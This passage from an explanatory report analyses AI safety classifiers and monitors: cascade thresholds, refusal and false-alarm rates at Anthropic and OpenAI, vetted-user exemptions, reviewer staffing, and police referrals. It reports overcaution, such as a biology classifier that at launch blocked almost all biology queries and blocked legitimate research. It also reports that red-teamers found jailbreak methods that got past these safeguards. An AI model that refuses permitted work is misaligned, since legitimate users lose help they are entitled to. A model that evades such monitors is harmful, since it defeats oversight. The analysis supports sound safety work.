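Each z is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Suppose the probe gives an exchange a probability of 0.95 and the classifier gives it 0.10. The logits are 2.94 and −2.20, and their weighted sum is 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. In a simple cascade, the classifier's low score would have cleared the exchange. With the weighted sum, the outcome depends on the final threshold, and a very high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score.

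In the trial on live traffic, the system marked fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on for refusal.

An offline experiment suggested that sending an even smaller share of traffic to the second classifier might be enough. On the attack data, a cascade that averaged the two logits caught more harmful exchanges than the Haiku classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. To use that little compute, a cascade can send no more than about 1% of traffic to the second classifier. The production cascade sends more than five times as much, which is a sensible margin because the offline data contained only attacks already made against other systems.

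Anthropic also paid people to attack each system. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Participants found two in about 226,000 attempts on the single classifier, five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade and one in 198,000 on the production version. These counts show no sign that cascading weakened the defence, but they are too small to rank the systems. At the earlier cascade's rate, participants would have found fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, close to the one they found on the production version. Experts outside the paid program also found methods that worked on the earlier cascade across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

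### Sending on only the uncertain cases

An alternative design uses two thresholds on the first stage. Scores below the lower threshold pass without an alarm, scores above the upper threshold raise one immediately, and only the cases in between go to the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested this as a likely improvement on their own single threshold. The system's detection rate is

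d = d_high + d_mid · d₂

Here d_high is the share of harmful exchanges that score above the upper threshold, d_mid is the share in the middle band, and d₂ is the second stage's detection rate within that band. Applying the same formula to harmless exchanges gives the false-alarm rate. The system still misses harmful exchanges that score below the lower threshold. False alarms above the upper threshold are now final, so the system's false-alarm rate can't fall below the first stage's rate at that threshold.

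When harm is rare, the upper threshold saves very little computation. Suppose the first stage's scores for harmful and harmless exchanges in the worked example follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the upper threshold to flag 0.01% of harmless exchanges. About 1,000 harmless and 330 harmful exchanges a day would skip the second stage, which would still have to read the other 499,600. The threshold mainly affects errors. If the second stage would have missed a tenth of those 330, the cascade catches about 33 more harmful exchanges but raises up to 1,000 more false alarms. An upper threshold therefore makes sense only if the first stage's highest scores are very reliable.

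McKenzie and colleagues tested an early form of this idea with probes, and later work on cascades at Anthropic and Google cites their results. They ranked all test cases by probe score and sent the k% closest to the median to a language model. Those cases received the average of the two scores, and the rest kept the probe's score. The researchers also tried sending the cases with the highest or lowest scores, and tried using the maximum of the two scores or the language model's score alone. Choosing cases near the median and averaging the scores gave the most consistent results.

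Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same AUROC as running that model on every case. Combining the probe with a language model usually beat either one alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. There were two exceptions. The strongest language model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did at least as well without the probe, although the cascade came close using a fraction of the compute. Adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B, one of the weakest, gave much worse results than the probe alone. Averaging the two scores helps only if the language model's score contains useful information and is on a scale comparable to the probe's.

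These results support combining the two kinds of monitor, but not this way of choosing cases. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the two classes. In traffic where 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the median exchange is ordinary. The 40% of exchanges closest to the median would run from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so the most suspicious exchanges would never get a second check. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the method for deployment. The results are also AUROC values rather than detection rates at a low false-alarm rate.

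### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe for cyber-misuse requests with a prompted Gemini model. When the probe's score fell between two thresholds, the Gemini model's classification replaced the probe's. The researchers set the thresholds by minimising error instead of centring the band between them on the median.

Their method for finding the thresholds starts with the language model judging every case. It then considers handing cases over to the probe from either end of the score range. Clearing the k lowest-scoring cases without the language model changes the total error by

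L(k) = Σ (loss if the probe clears case i − loss if the language model judges case i)

where the sum runs over those k cases. A second function, R(k), does the same for flagging the k highest-scoring cases. The two ends don't affect each other, so the total change is L(k_low) + R(k_high). After smoothing out the bumps in both curves, the method can always extend whichever end adds the least error per language-model call saved. The total error can even fall at first, because the probe is right about some cases that the language model gets wrong.

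For some fixed budgets, the best result requires choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which has the security drawback noted earlier. A single fixed pair is always enough to reach the point with the lowest error.

The table compares the cascade with its parts, using the weighted average of error rates described earlier.

| Classifier | Weighted test error | Cost relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash on every case |
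|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 2.64% | less than 1/10,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 2.04% | 1 |
| Probe, with Flash for uncertain cases | below 2.04% (shown only in a graph) | about 1/50 |

At its lowest error, the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, although one appendix puts the share at about 3%. Neither share matches the table, which lists the cascade's cost as 1/50 that of running Flash on everything. If all inputs were equally long, sending 8% to Flash would bring the cost to about 1/12, and sending 3% would bring it to about 1/33. The 1/50 figure probably comes from a cheaper pair of thresholds that still had a lower error than Flash alone. Both shares come from evaluation data, in which attacks are much more common than in live traffic.

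Past the best point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error. Cascades with Flash as the second stage beat those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

The advantage over Flash alone is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the cascades. The intervals also measure different things. For the probe, the interval reflects how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. For Flash, it reflects only the limited size of the test set. For the cascade, the researchers combined the two by approximating its error as

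error ≈ (1 − e) · probe error + e · Flash error

With e at 8%, this formula gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The formula treats the cases sent to Flash as a random sample, whereas the cascade gains its advantage by sending those the probe is most likely to get wrong. The resulting interval is therefore only a rough guide.

The researchers also compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best one look slightly better than it is. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. There is strong evidence that the cascade costs far less than Flash and reasonably good evidence that it is about as accurate, but it is unclear whether it is more accurate.

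## False-alarm rates accepted when an alarm blocks the answer

A false alarm that blocks an answer directly affects the user, so developers keep such alarms much rarer than alarms that only trigger a second check. Anthropic's recent systems for blocking weapons requests refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. The company has accepted far more alarms on one of its most capable models, where an alarm usually moves the user to a weaker model instead of causing a refusal.

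### Refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers

In 2025, the first Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues write that these increases limited how widely the system could be deployed. They measured four later versions on production traffic and paid people to attack each one. The table also gives each refusal rate as a number of refusals per day for the example service with 10 million daily exchanges. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

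| System | Traffic refused | Refusals per day in the example | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 0.38% (increase) | 38,000 | not measured this way |
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 0.073% | 7,300 | 0.0187 (13 in 695,000) |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 3,800 | 0.0089 (2 in 226,000) |
| Cascade of two text-based classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 | 0.0088 (5 in 569,000) |
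| Cascade that starts with a probe | 0.050% | 5,000 | 0.0051 (1 in 198,000) |

The largest drop in refusals came before any of the new designs. The rebuilt system has the same structure as the 2025 version but refused only about a fifth as much. Chance can't explain the difference, because even with the small 2025 sample, the earlier version's true rate was probably between 0.2% and 0.6%. Stricter thresholds probably explain much of it. Sharma and colleagues let the first version flag up to 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues allowed the rebuilt one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but 0.05% is 32% below the rebuilt system's rate.

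The single classifier that reads the answer together with the question had about half the refusal rate and about half the vulnerability rate of the rebuilt system. The extra context may reduce both kinds of error, because an answer that is ambiguous alone can be clearly harmless or clearly harmful when read with the question.

The cascade with a probe refused more traffic than the two systems before it. In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text-based classifiers did, which could partly explain the difference. The systems also protected different models, whose users may make different kinds of requests.

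The evidence that the newer systems are more robust is moderate. People found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, less than half the rate for the rebuilt one. If all four were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a gap this large in the same direction would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. But attempts aren't independent, since one person can make thousands of them, and the researchers changed the payments and the test questions along the way. The time attackers needed also suggests that the newer systems are more robust. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the rebuilt system, and by the participants' own reports they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one such method worked on the single classifier, and it took 100 hours.

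### What a production refusal rate includes

Cunningham and colleagues used the 0.1% limit on WildChat to set the refusal thresholds for the rebuilt system, the single classifier, and the text-based cascade. All three refused less than 0.1% of live traffic. Calibrating on a public dataset therefore erred toward too few refusals, the opposite of what happened with Gao's 10% thresholds in AgentDojo.

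The 0.1% limit and the production figures are flag rates, so they include correct refusals. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the example, only 1,000 exchanges a day are harmful, so at least 4,000 of the 5,000 daily refusals would be mistakes and the false-alarm rate would be at least 0.04%. At the 0.38% rate of 2025, at least 37,000 of 38,000 refusals would be mistakes. But if 1 in 2,000 exchanges were harmful, all 5,000 refusals could be correct. Only people who read a sample of the refusals can determine how many are mistakes.

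The rate is also per query, so as many as 0.5% of harmless ten-message conversations could contain a refusal.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the result. Once a system blocks answers, users may rephrase their questions and try again, and some of those attempts would also be refused.

### Switching to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an alarm sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the company told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.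 It accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model quickly, and it considered an answer from Opus far better for the user than a refusal.

This rate is a share of sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the probe cascade refused. If sessions averaged ten requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to between 0.5% and 5% of requests, depending on how alarms cluster, which is 10 to 100 times the probe cascade's rate. The true figure may be lower because 5% is an upper limit. The new classifiers also cover many more subjects than the weapons classifiers did.

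The cost rule shows why an operator might accept more alarms of this kind. The cost of a false alarm is now c, which is what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker model's answer. The cost of a miss is H_s − H_w, where H_s is the expected harm if the stronger model answers a harmful request and H_w the expected harm if the weaker one does. The threshold becomes

p > c / (c + H_s − H_w)

Suppose a weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and the weaker model gives no harmful help at all. A miss that was as bad as 1,000 refusals is then as bad as 10,000 switches to the weaker model. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best false-alarm rate rises from 0.74% to 3.6%, and detection rises from 88% to 96%. False alarms increase from about 74,000 to 360,000 a day, but because each one is a tenth as bad, the total burden on harmless users falls by about half.

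The benefit shrinks if the weaker model can also help with the harmful request, because H_s − H_w gets smaller. Anthropic's rules for its Opus models follow this logic. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not switch models for biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it passes requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to Opus 5. Attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning are blocked outright.

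A switch can still inconvenience a harmless user. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request can then set off the same classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger an alarm. For developers who use Anthropic's API, a false alarm stops the request unless they have set up automatic switching.

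False alarms can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those stopped by its biology classifiers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says the charges apply to the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but its help page doesn't give the rates.

### Correcting the biology classifier for Fable 5

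Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It argued that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Two months after the launch, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests that switched to another model by about 85% in the company's tests.

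Besides moving the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the rules that describe forbidden and permitted content, with exceptions for many harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The launch version had blocked a wide safety margin of requests that were almost certainly harmless. The new version has a narrower margin and allows most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

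If the launch version had blocked every biology request, an 85% cut would still leave about 15% of them blocked. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve harmful ends. The announcement gives no detection rate for either version, so it is unclear whether blocking fewer harmless requests also meant missing more harmful ones.

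The remaining alarms include many on legitimate work. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and tells users to expect high rates of switching on offensive cybersecurity techniques. Anthropic counts an alarm as a false positive only when the content is outside the area the classifier is meant to cover. An alarm on a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus can therefore count as correct, but it is a false alarm under the definition used here because the researcher intends no harm. Under Anthropic's definition, a developer whose classifier covers more dual-use subjects can block many more legitimate users and still report the same false-positive rate.

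Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of Fable's class for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false alarms.

### Detection and false alarms at OpenAI

The topic classifier in OpenAI's cascade passes conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a reasoning model that blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in 2026, gives the combined system's detection rates on a deliberately difficult test set. The
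 cases came from production traffic, OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic examples.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall rate counts a conversation as caught when the check on either the prompt or the answer raises an alarm, the two checks miss many of the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, together they would catch about 99% of the biology cases and 95% of the cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer raises the detection rate by less than one percentage point over checking the answer alone.

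OpenAI published no false-alarm rate beside these figures, so readers can infer little about where the thresholds lie. A system could reach 94.8% by blocking a large share of harmless biology questions. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI reported 84% for its biology monitor on a test set for an earlier product, but the two sets may differ in difficulty, so the figures can't establish a trend.

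SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured how often OpenAI's models, with their safeguards on, refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones, which gives both error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
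| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The newer system caught more harmful requests but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. Suppose 1% of traffic in the 10-million-exchange example concerns biology, this 1% includes all 1,000 harmful exchanges, and requests resemble those in the test. Switching to the newer system would then catch 167 more harmful exchanges a day and refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones, which is about 22 extra refusals for each additional harmful exchange caught. An operator who considered a miss as bad as 1,000 refusals would easily accept this.

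These rates are for the whole system. SecureBio counted a request as refused if the safeguards blocked it or if a panel of language models judged that the answer avoided the question. Some of the additional refusals may come from Astra itself, which OpenAI had trained to be more cautious. On OpenAI's biology test without the monitors, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for Sol. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that answers not counted as refusals varied in risk, so the detection rate does not measure the harm prevented.

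Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probe raises false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which is 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade with a probe. Google DeepMind's probe would therefore be a poor basis for blocking answers without a second check.

A detection rate on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well a classifier stops people who keep trying. In one internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best automated attack completed 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks with blocking off and 10.0% with blocking on. After OpenAI added protections, the same attack completed none. But in every round of testing, often within hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found attacks that worked across many cyber requests.

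OpenAI has also made some false alarms less disruptive without switching models. If a monitor of the model's activations signals that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. If that check finds nothing wrong, the user only has to wait. Another monitor checks for actions by Astra that the user didn't authorise, and can pause the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume.

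### Exemptions for vetted users

These alarms most affect people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects. An operator can raise the threshold for them after checking who they are, and the cost rule supports doing so. If vetting makes harmful requests ten times rarer in a group, the likelihood ratio required for an alarm rises about tenfold. Blocking a professional's work may also do more harm than blocking a casual question, which would raise the threshold further.

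Anthropic offers cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI has similar programs. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that advanced cybersecurity work would first be open to a group of testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue, a version of the model with fewer restrictions on defensive work.

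OpenAI measured how many security tasks its models completed with and without this exemption:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra could do most of this work, so the safeguards must account for nearly all of the failures in the standard version. A defender without access would find the model almost useless for these tasks. OpenAI restricts some of this work on purpose, so many of these blocks would not be errors under its own policy.

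Daybreak Blue keeps many restrictions. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with the exemption. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous requests. For accounts it considers risky, it makes the model refuse more dual-use requests than usual.

Approving the wrong person during vetting can do more damage than missing one harmful message, because it lowers the safeguards for every later request from that account. A thief who takes over a vetted account also gets the lowered safeguards, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on additional account security.

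Exemptions also leave out some harmless users. An individual can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity program by verifying their identity, but its biology program and Anthropic's life sciences program are for organisations. A student or independent researcher in biology therefore depends on the general classifier's accuracy.

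## False-alarm rates accepted when an alarm goes to a human reviewer

When every alarm goes to a person, the operator can accept only as many false alarms as reviewers have time to read. A false alarm takes a few minutes to review and reduces the user's privacy. It does more damage if the reviewer wrongly confirms it and the operator closes the account or calls the police.

No single false-alarm rate suits every service, because the same rate creates far more work on a large one. Users of the gaming platform Roblox send 6.1 billion chat messages a day, according to HeadTopics' *Roblox Allowed Users to Recreate Southport Attacker Avatars, Inquiry Told*. The company has about 400 full-time safety staff and thousands of contractors who support moderation. If a monitor flagged 0.01% of those messages, it would raise 610,000 alarms a day. Even if reviewers spent only 30 seconds on each alarm and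 read for six hours per shift, Roblox would need about 850 of them on duty every day.

### Staffing the example service

The service with 10 million exchanges a day needs fewer people, but each case takes longer because a reviewer has to read part of a conversation. Suppose a review takes five minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours per shift, which makes 72 cases. Each employee works 220 days a year, and the queue runs every day. With detection fixed at 90%, as in the first example, the two false-alarm rates lead to these figures:

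| | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | about 100,900 | about 5,900 |
| Reviewers on duty each day | about 1,400 | 82 |
| Employees needed | about 2,300 | about 136 |
| Review time per harmful exchange found | 9.3 hours | 33 minutes |

If the operator reaches the lower false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, as in the bell-curve example, only 622 of about 5,600 alarms are for harmful exchanges. The operator would still need about 78 reviewers a day because most alarms would be false. An automatic second stage, as in the cascade described earlier, can cut alarms to a similar number while missing fewer harmful exchanges.

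### Which case to read first

Reading the highest scores first is a poor rule when some harms are much worse than others. Let p be the probability that a case is real, h the harm that each minute of delay adds if it is, and t the time a review takes. If a reviewer reads case A before case B, B waits t_A minutes longer, at an expected cost of t_A · p_B · h_B. The opposite order costs t_B · p_A · h_A. Reading A first is therefore better when

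p_A · h_A / t_A > p_B · h_B / t_B

Suppose case A has a 2% chance of being a planned attack and takes 20 minutes to review, while case B has a 60% chance of being spam and takes one minute. Suppose also that a minute's delay is 1,000 times as harmful for an attack as for spam. Multiplying each case's probability by its relative harm and dividing by its review time gives A a priority of 1 and B a priority of 0.6. The reviewer should therefore start with A, although it is almost certainly a false alarm.

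Ordering by severity therefore tends to put low-precision cases at the front of the queue. It can also leave minor cases unread while serious ones keep arriving, so an operator may want to reserve some review time for the minor ones.

### When the queue is full

A review team needs spare capacity to absorb temporary increases in false alarms. The 82 reviewers in the table can read 5,904 cases a day, only about four more than arrive. If the false-alarm rate doubled for a single day, they would fall about 5,000 cases behind and need about three years to catch up. With 100 reviewers, the backlog would be about 3,700 cases, and they would clear it in about three days.

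A smaller calibration set can cause such a surge. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined software that looks for intrusions in records of a computer's programs, files and network connections. They set one detector's threshold at the highest score in a calibration set of harmless data. When they used less of that data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 with the same detector and test data.

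When alarms exceed what reviewers can handle, the operator can let cases wait, discard some, or raise the threshold. The operator can also block the user until someone has read the case, but then every false alarm does the damage described in the previous section.

A fixed limit on alarms can discard real attacks. Moon and colleagues replayed saved scores in two-hour blocks to simulate analysts receiving alerts over time, with a rolling cap of ten alerts. In one dataset, four of five trained copies of a detector agreed on both candidates that belonged to a labelled attack. The system dropped both because alerts from earlier blocks had already filled the queue, but raising the cap recovered them.

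This counterexample doesn't show how often caps fail. The two candidates came from the same episode, so the cap caused only one missed attack. In a preregistered test on another dataset, Moon and colleagues found that a ten-alert cap kept both attacks, while a five-alert cap missed both. No analysts took part in either test.

The failure does show a weakness of filling places in order of arrival. An operator could let a more urgent case replace a less urgent one that nobody has read yet. This would have helped in the first dataset only if the attack candidates had ranked above some of the earlier alerts.

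Overall performance scores poorly predict what reviewers will find when they can read only a fixed number of items. Moon and colleagues compared two detectors, Kairos and Orthrus, using a score that summarises how many attacks a detector covers at each level of precision. On one computer's data, Kairos had the higher average score (0.154 against 0.120), though the difference was within the uncertainty. But all ten trained copies of Orthrus ranked every attack within the top 100 items, while only four of the five copies of Kairos did. Another copy of Orthrus scored 0.501, but an analyst would have had to read 6,754 items to reach the last attack.

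### How reviewers perform when most alarms are false

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

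Researchers later found the same effect in trained professionals. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the mammograms showed one, but 30% when similar cases were mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Some of these errors may come from answering too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search task when volunteers could correct their previous answer.

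These experiments used pictures, and people who read conversations may behave differently. But the results give a rough idea of what could happen in the example service. The table below uses the bell-curve detection rates and assumes that reviewers miss 30% of harmful exchanges at the higher false-alarm rate and 16% at the lower one. It also assumes that they wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms at both rates.

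| Per day | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges sent to reviewers | 900 | 622 |
| Harmful exchanges that reviewers confirm | 630 | about 522 |
| Harmless exchanges that reviewers wrongly confirm | about 2,000 | about 100 |
| Share of confirmed cases that are harmful | 24% | 84% |

With the lower threshold, the operator would find 278 more harmful exchanges a day if reviewers made no mistakes. With these error rates, it finds only 108 more and needs about 1,300 more reviewers on duty. The estimate of 2,000 wrong confirmations may be too high, because people also tend to report fewer false targets when real ones are rare. Even if the actual number were half that, most confirmed cases would be mistakes.

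An operator can measure how much reviewers miss by adding known harmful cases to the queue. This also makes harm less rare in the queue, which might keep reviewers more alert. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator would have to add about 10,200 test cases a day to raise the harmful share from 0.9% to 10%, which would increase the reviewers' work by about a tenth. The operator could also have two people read each case. This would double the reading time, but if their errors were independent, a 30% miss rate would fall to 9%.

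A published precision figure may not match what reviewers see. Moon and colleagues found an example in ThreaTrace, an intrusion detector that raised 994 alarms in one test. Its usual scoring method counts an alarm as correct if it falls on an item within two links of a labelled attack, which gave a precision of 93.8%. Only seven of the alarms (0.7%) were on items that carried the attack label. Some of the others might still have helped an analyst find the attack, but being near an attack doesn't prove that an alarm is useful.

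### Catching users instead of messages

A reviewer who confirms one harmful message can stop the user from sending more. A monitor that sends alarms to a reviewer can therefore miss most harmful messages and still catch most people who need to send many. Under the earlier formula, a monitor that detects only 5% of harmful messages has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are independent. A user whose phrasing the monitor misses may send all 100 messages without triggering an alarm. Reviewers also have to reach the case before the user finishes, and closing the account has to stop them from continuing elsewhere.

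False alarms accumulate in the same way, as shown earlier. If the operator groups alarms by account, reviewers can judge a user's messages together without opening that user's history several times.

### OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process with several steps. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. A small share of cases that suggest serious real-world harm goes to a deeper investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans.

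The process therefore has at least three thresholds: one for the automatic alarm, one for a ban and one for a police referral. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, showed how much can depend on the referral threshold. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After reviewers read the case, OpenAI had banned the account but had not told the police, because it had seen no credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral.

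The monitor's alarm was therefore correct, and a lower threshold would not have changed the decision. Employees disagreed about the case. About a dozen of them discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to notify the Canadian authorities, according to 444.hu's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). OpenAI told the *Journal* that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause a user and their family.

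By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria and no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. She also promised periodic checks of the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence.

Outsiders have too little information to judge the original decision. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI had not shared the conversation with the public or the Canadian government when it sent the letter. It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved, because the police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

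The ban was also weakened by the attacker's use of a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name. A reviewer's correct decision to ban a user does little good if the user can return without raising another alarm.

The cost rule from earlier needs one more term for police referrals. Let p be the probability that a user is planning an attack, q the probability that a referral would prevent it, H the harm of the attack and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. A referral is worthwhile when

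p · q · H > (1 − p) · C

Suppose an attack is as bad as 10,000 wrongful referrals, and the police could prevent one in ten of the planned attacks they hear about. The company should then refer any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of planning an attack. Among users who only just meet that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 would be innocent.

The calculation treats q as fixed, but it probably falls as referrals increase, because the police have limited time too. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* quotes YouTube's head of UK public policy making this argument to the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport stabbings. He said it would be impractical to report every piece of hate speech that the site removes. YouTube has an interest in avoiding the work, but his argument is reasonable for hate speech as a whole. It is weaker for the far smaller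 number of posts that suggest a planned attack.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). O'Leary had put the number of ChatGPT users at hundreds of millions, so the company referred at most about one user in a million. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how many alarms its staff had reviewed, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters. The figure is therefore not enough to calculate the precision of the referrals or the share of dangerous users they caught.

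Individual cases can also take a long time to resolve, and until they are resolved, nobody can confidently count the referral as a true or false alarm. Rijo describes a case cited by OpenAI in which the Brazilian authorities received the company's information through the FBI and arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

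A court may eventually decide whether OpenAI's internal threshold for telling the police was too high. British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 over the decision not to tell the police. The claims are all untested, and no court has yet applied a duty to tell the police to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that the old referral criteria excluded at least one person who later killed, but one case can't settle where the threshold should be. Judging the new criteria also requires knowing how many harmless users meet them. OpenAI could estimate this by applying both sets of criteria to a random sample of old cases and having experts review the accounts that meet only the new ones.

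### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Companies report far more suspected child sexual abuse than planned violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from the company to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day for possible violence.

The difference in volume partly reflects a different threshold. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, whether or not the danger is imminent. Some of the detection is also easier, because a system can compare an uploaded file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of images that people have already identified as illegal. New images and written conversations require a classifier or human judgement, which leaves more room for error.

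Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that only about half of the roughly 205,000 reports it received from the clearing house in 2024 were relevant under German criminal law. The other half were not necessarily classifier errors, because the reports came from many companies and detection methods, and material that companies must report in the United States may be legal in Germany. Precision for investigators can therefore be much lower than precision measured against a company's own rules.

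A wrong report does more harm than giving a reviewer one more alarm to read. An innocent user may lose an account or face an investigation, and police spend time they could have used to find a child in danger. A company can reduce this harm by having people check uncertain alarms before reporting them, though the reviewers then have to look at disturbing material.

### What regulators require

The two main European rules on automated moderation require companies to consider error rates, but neither sets a maximum. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. The largest platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language.

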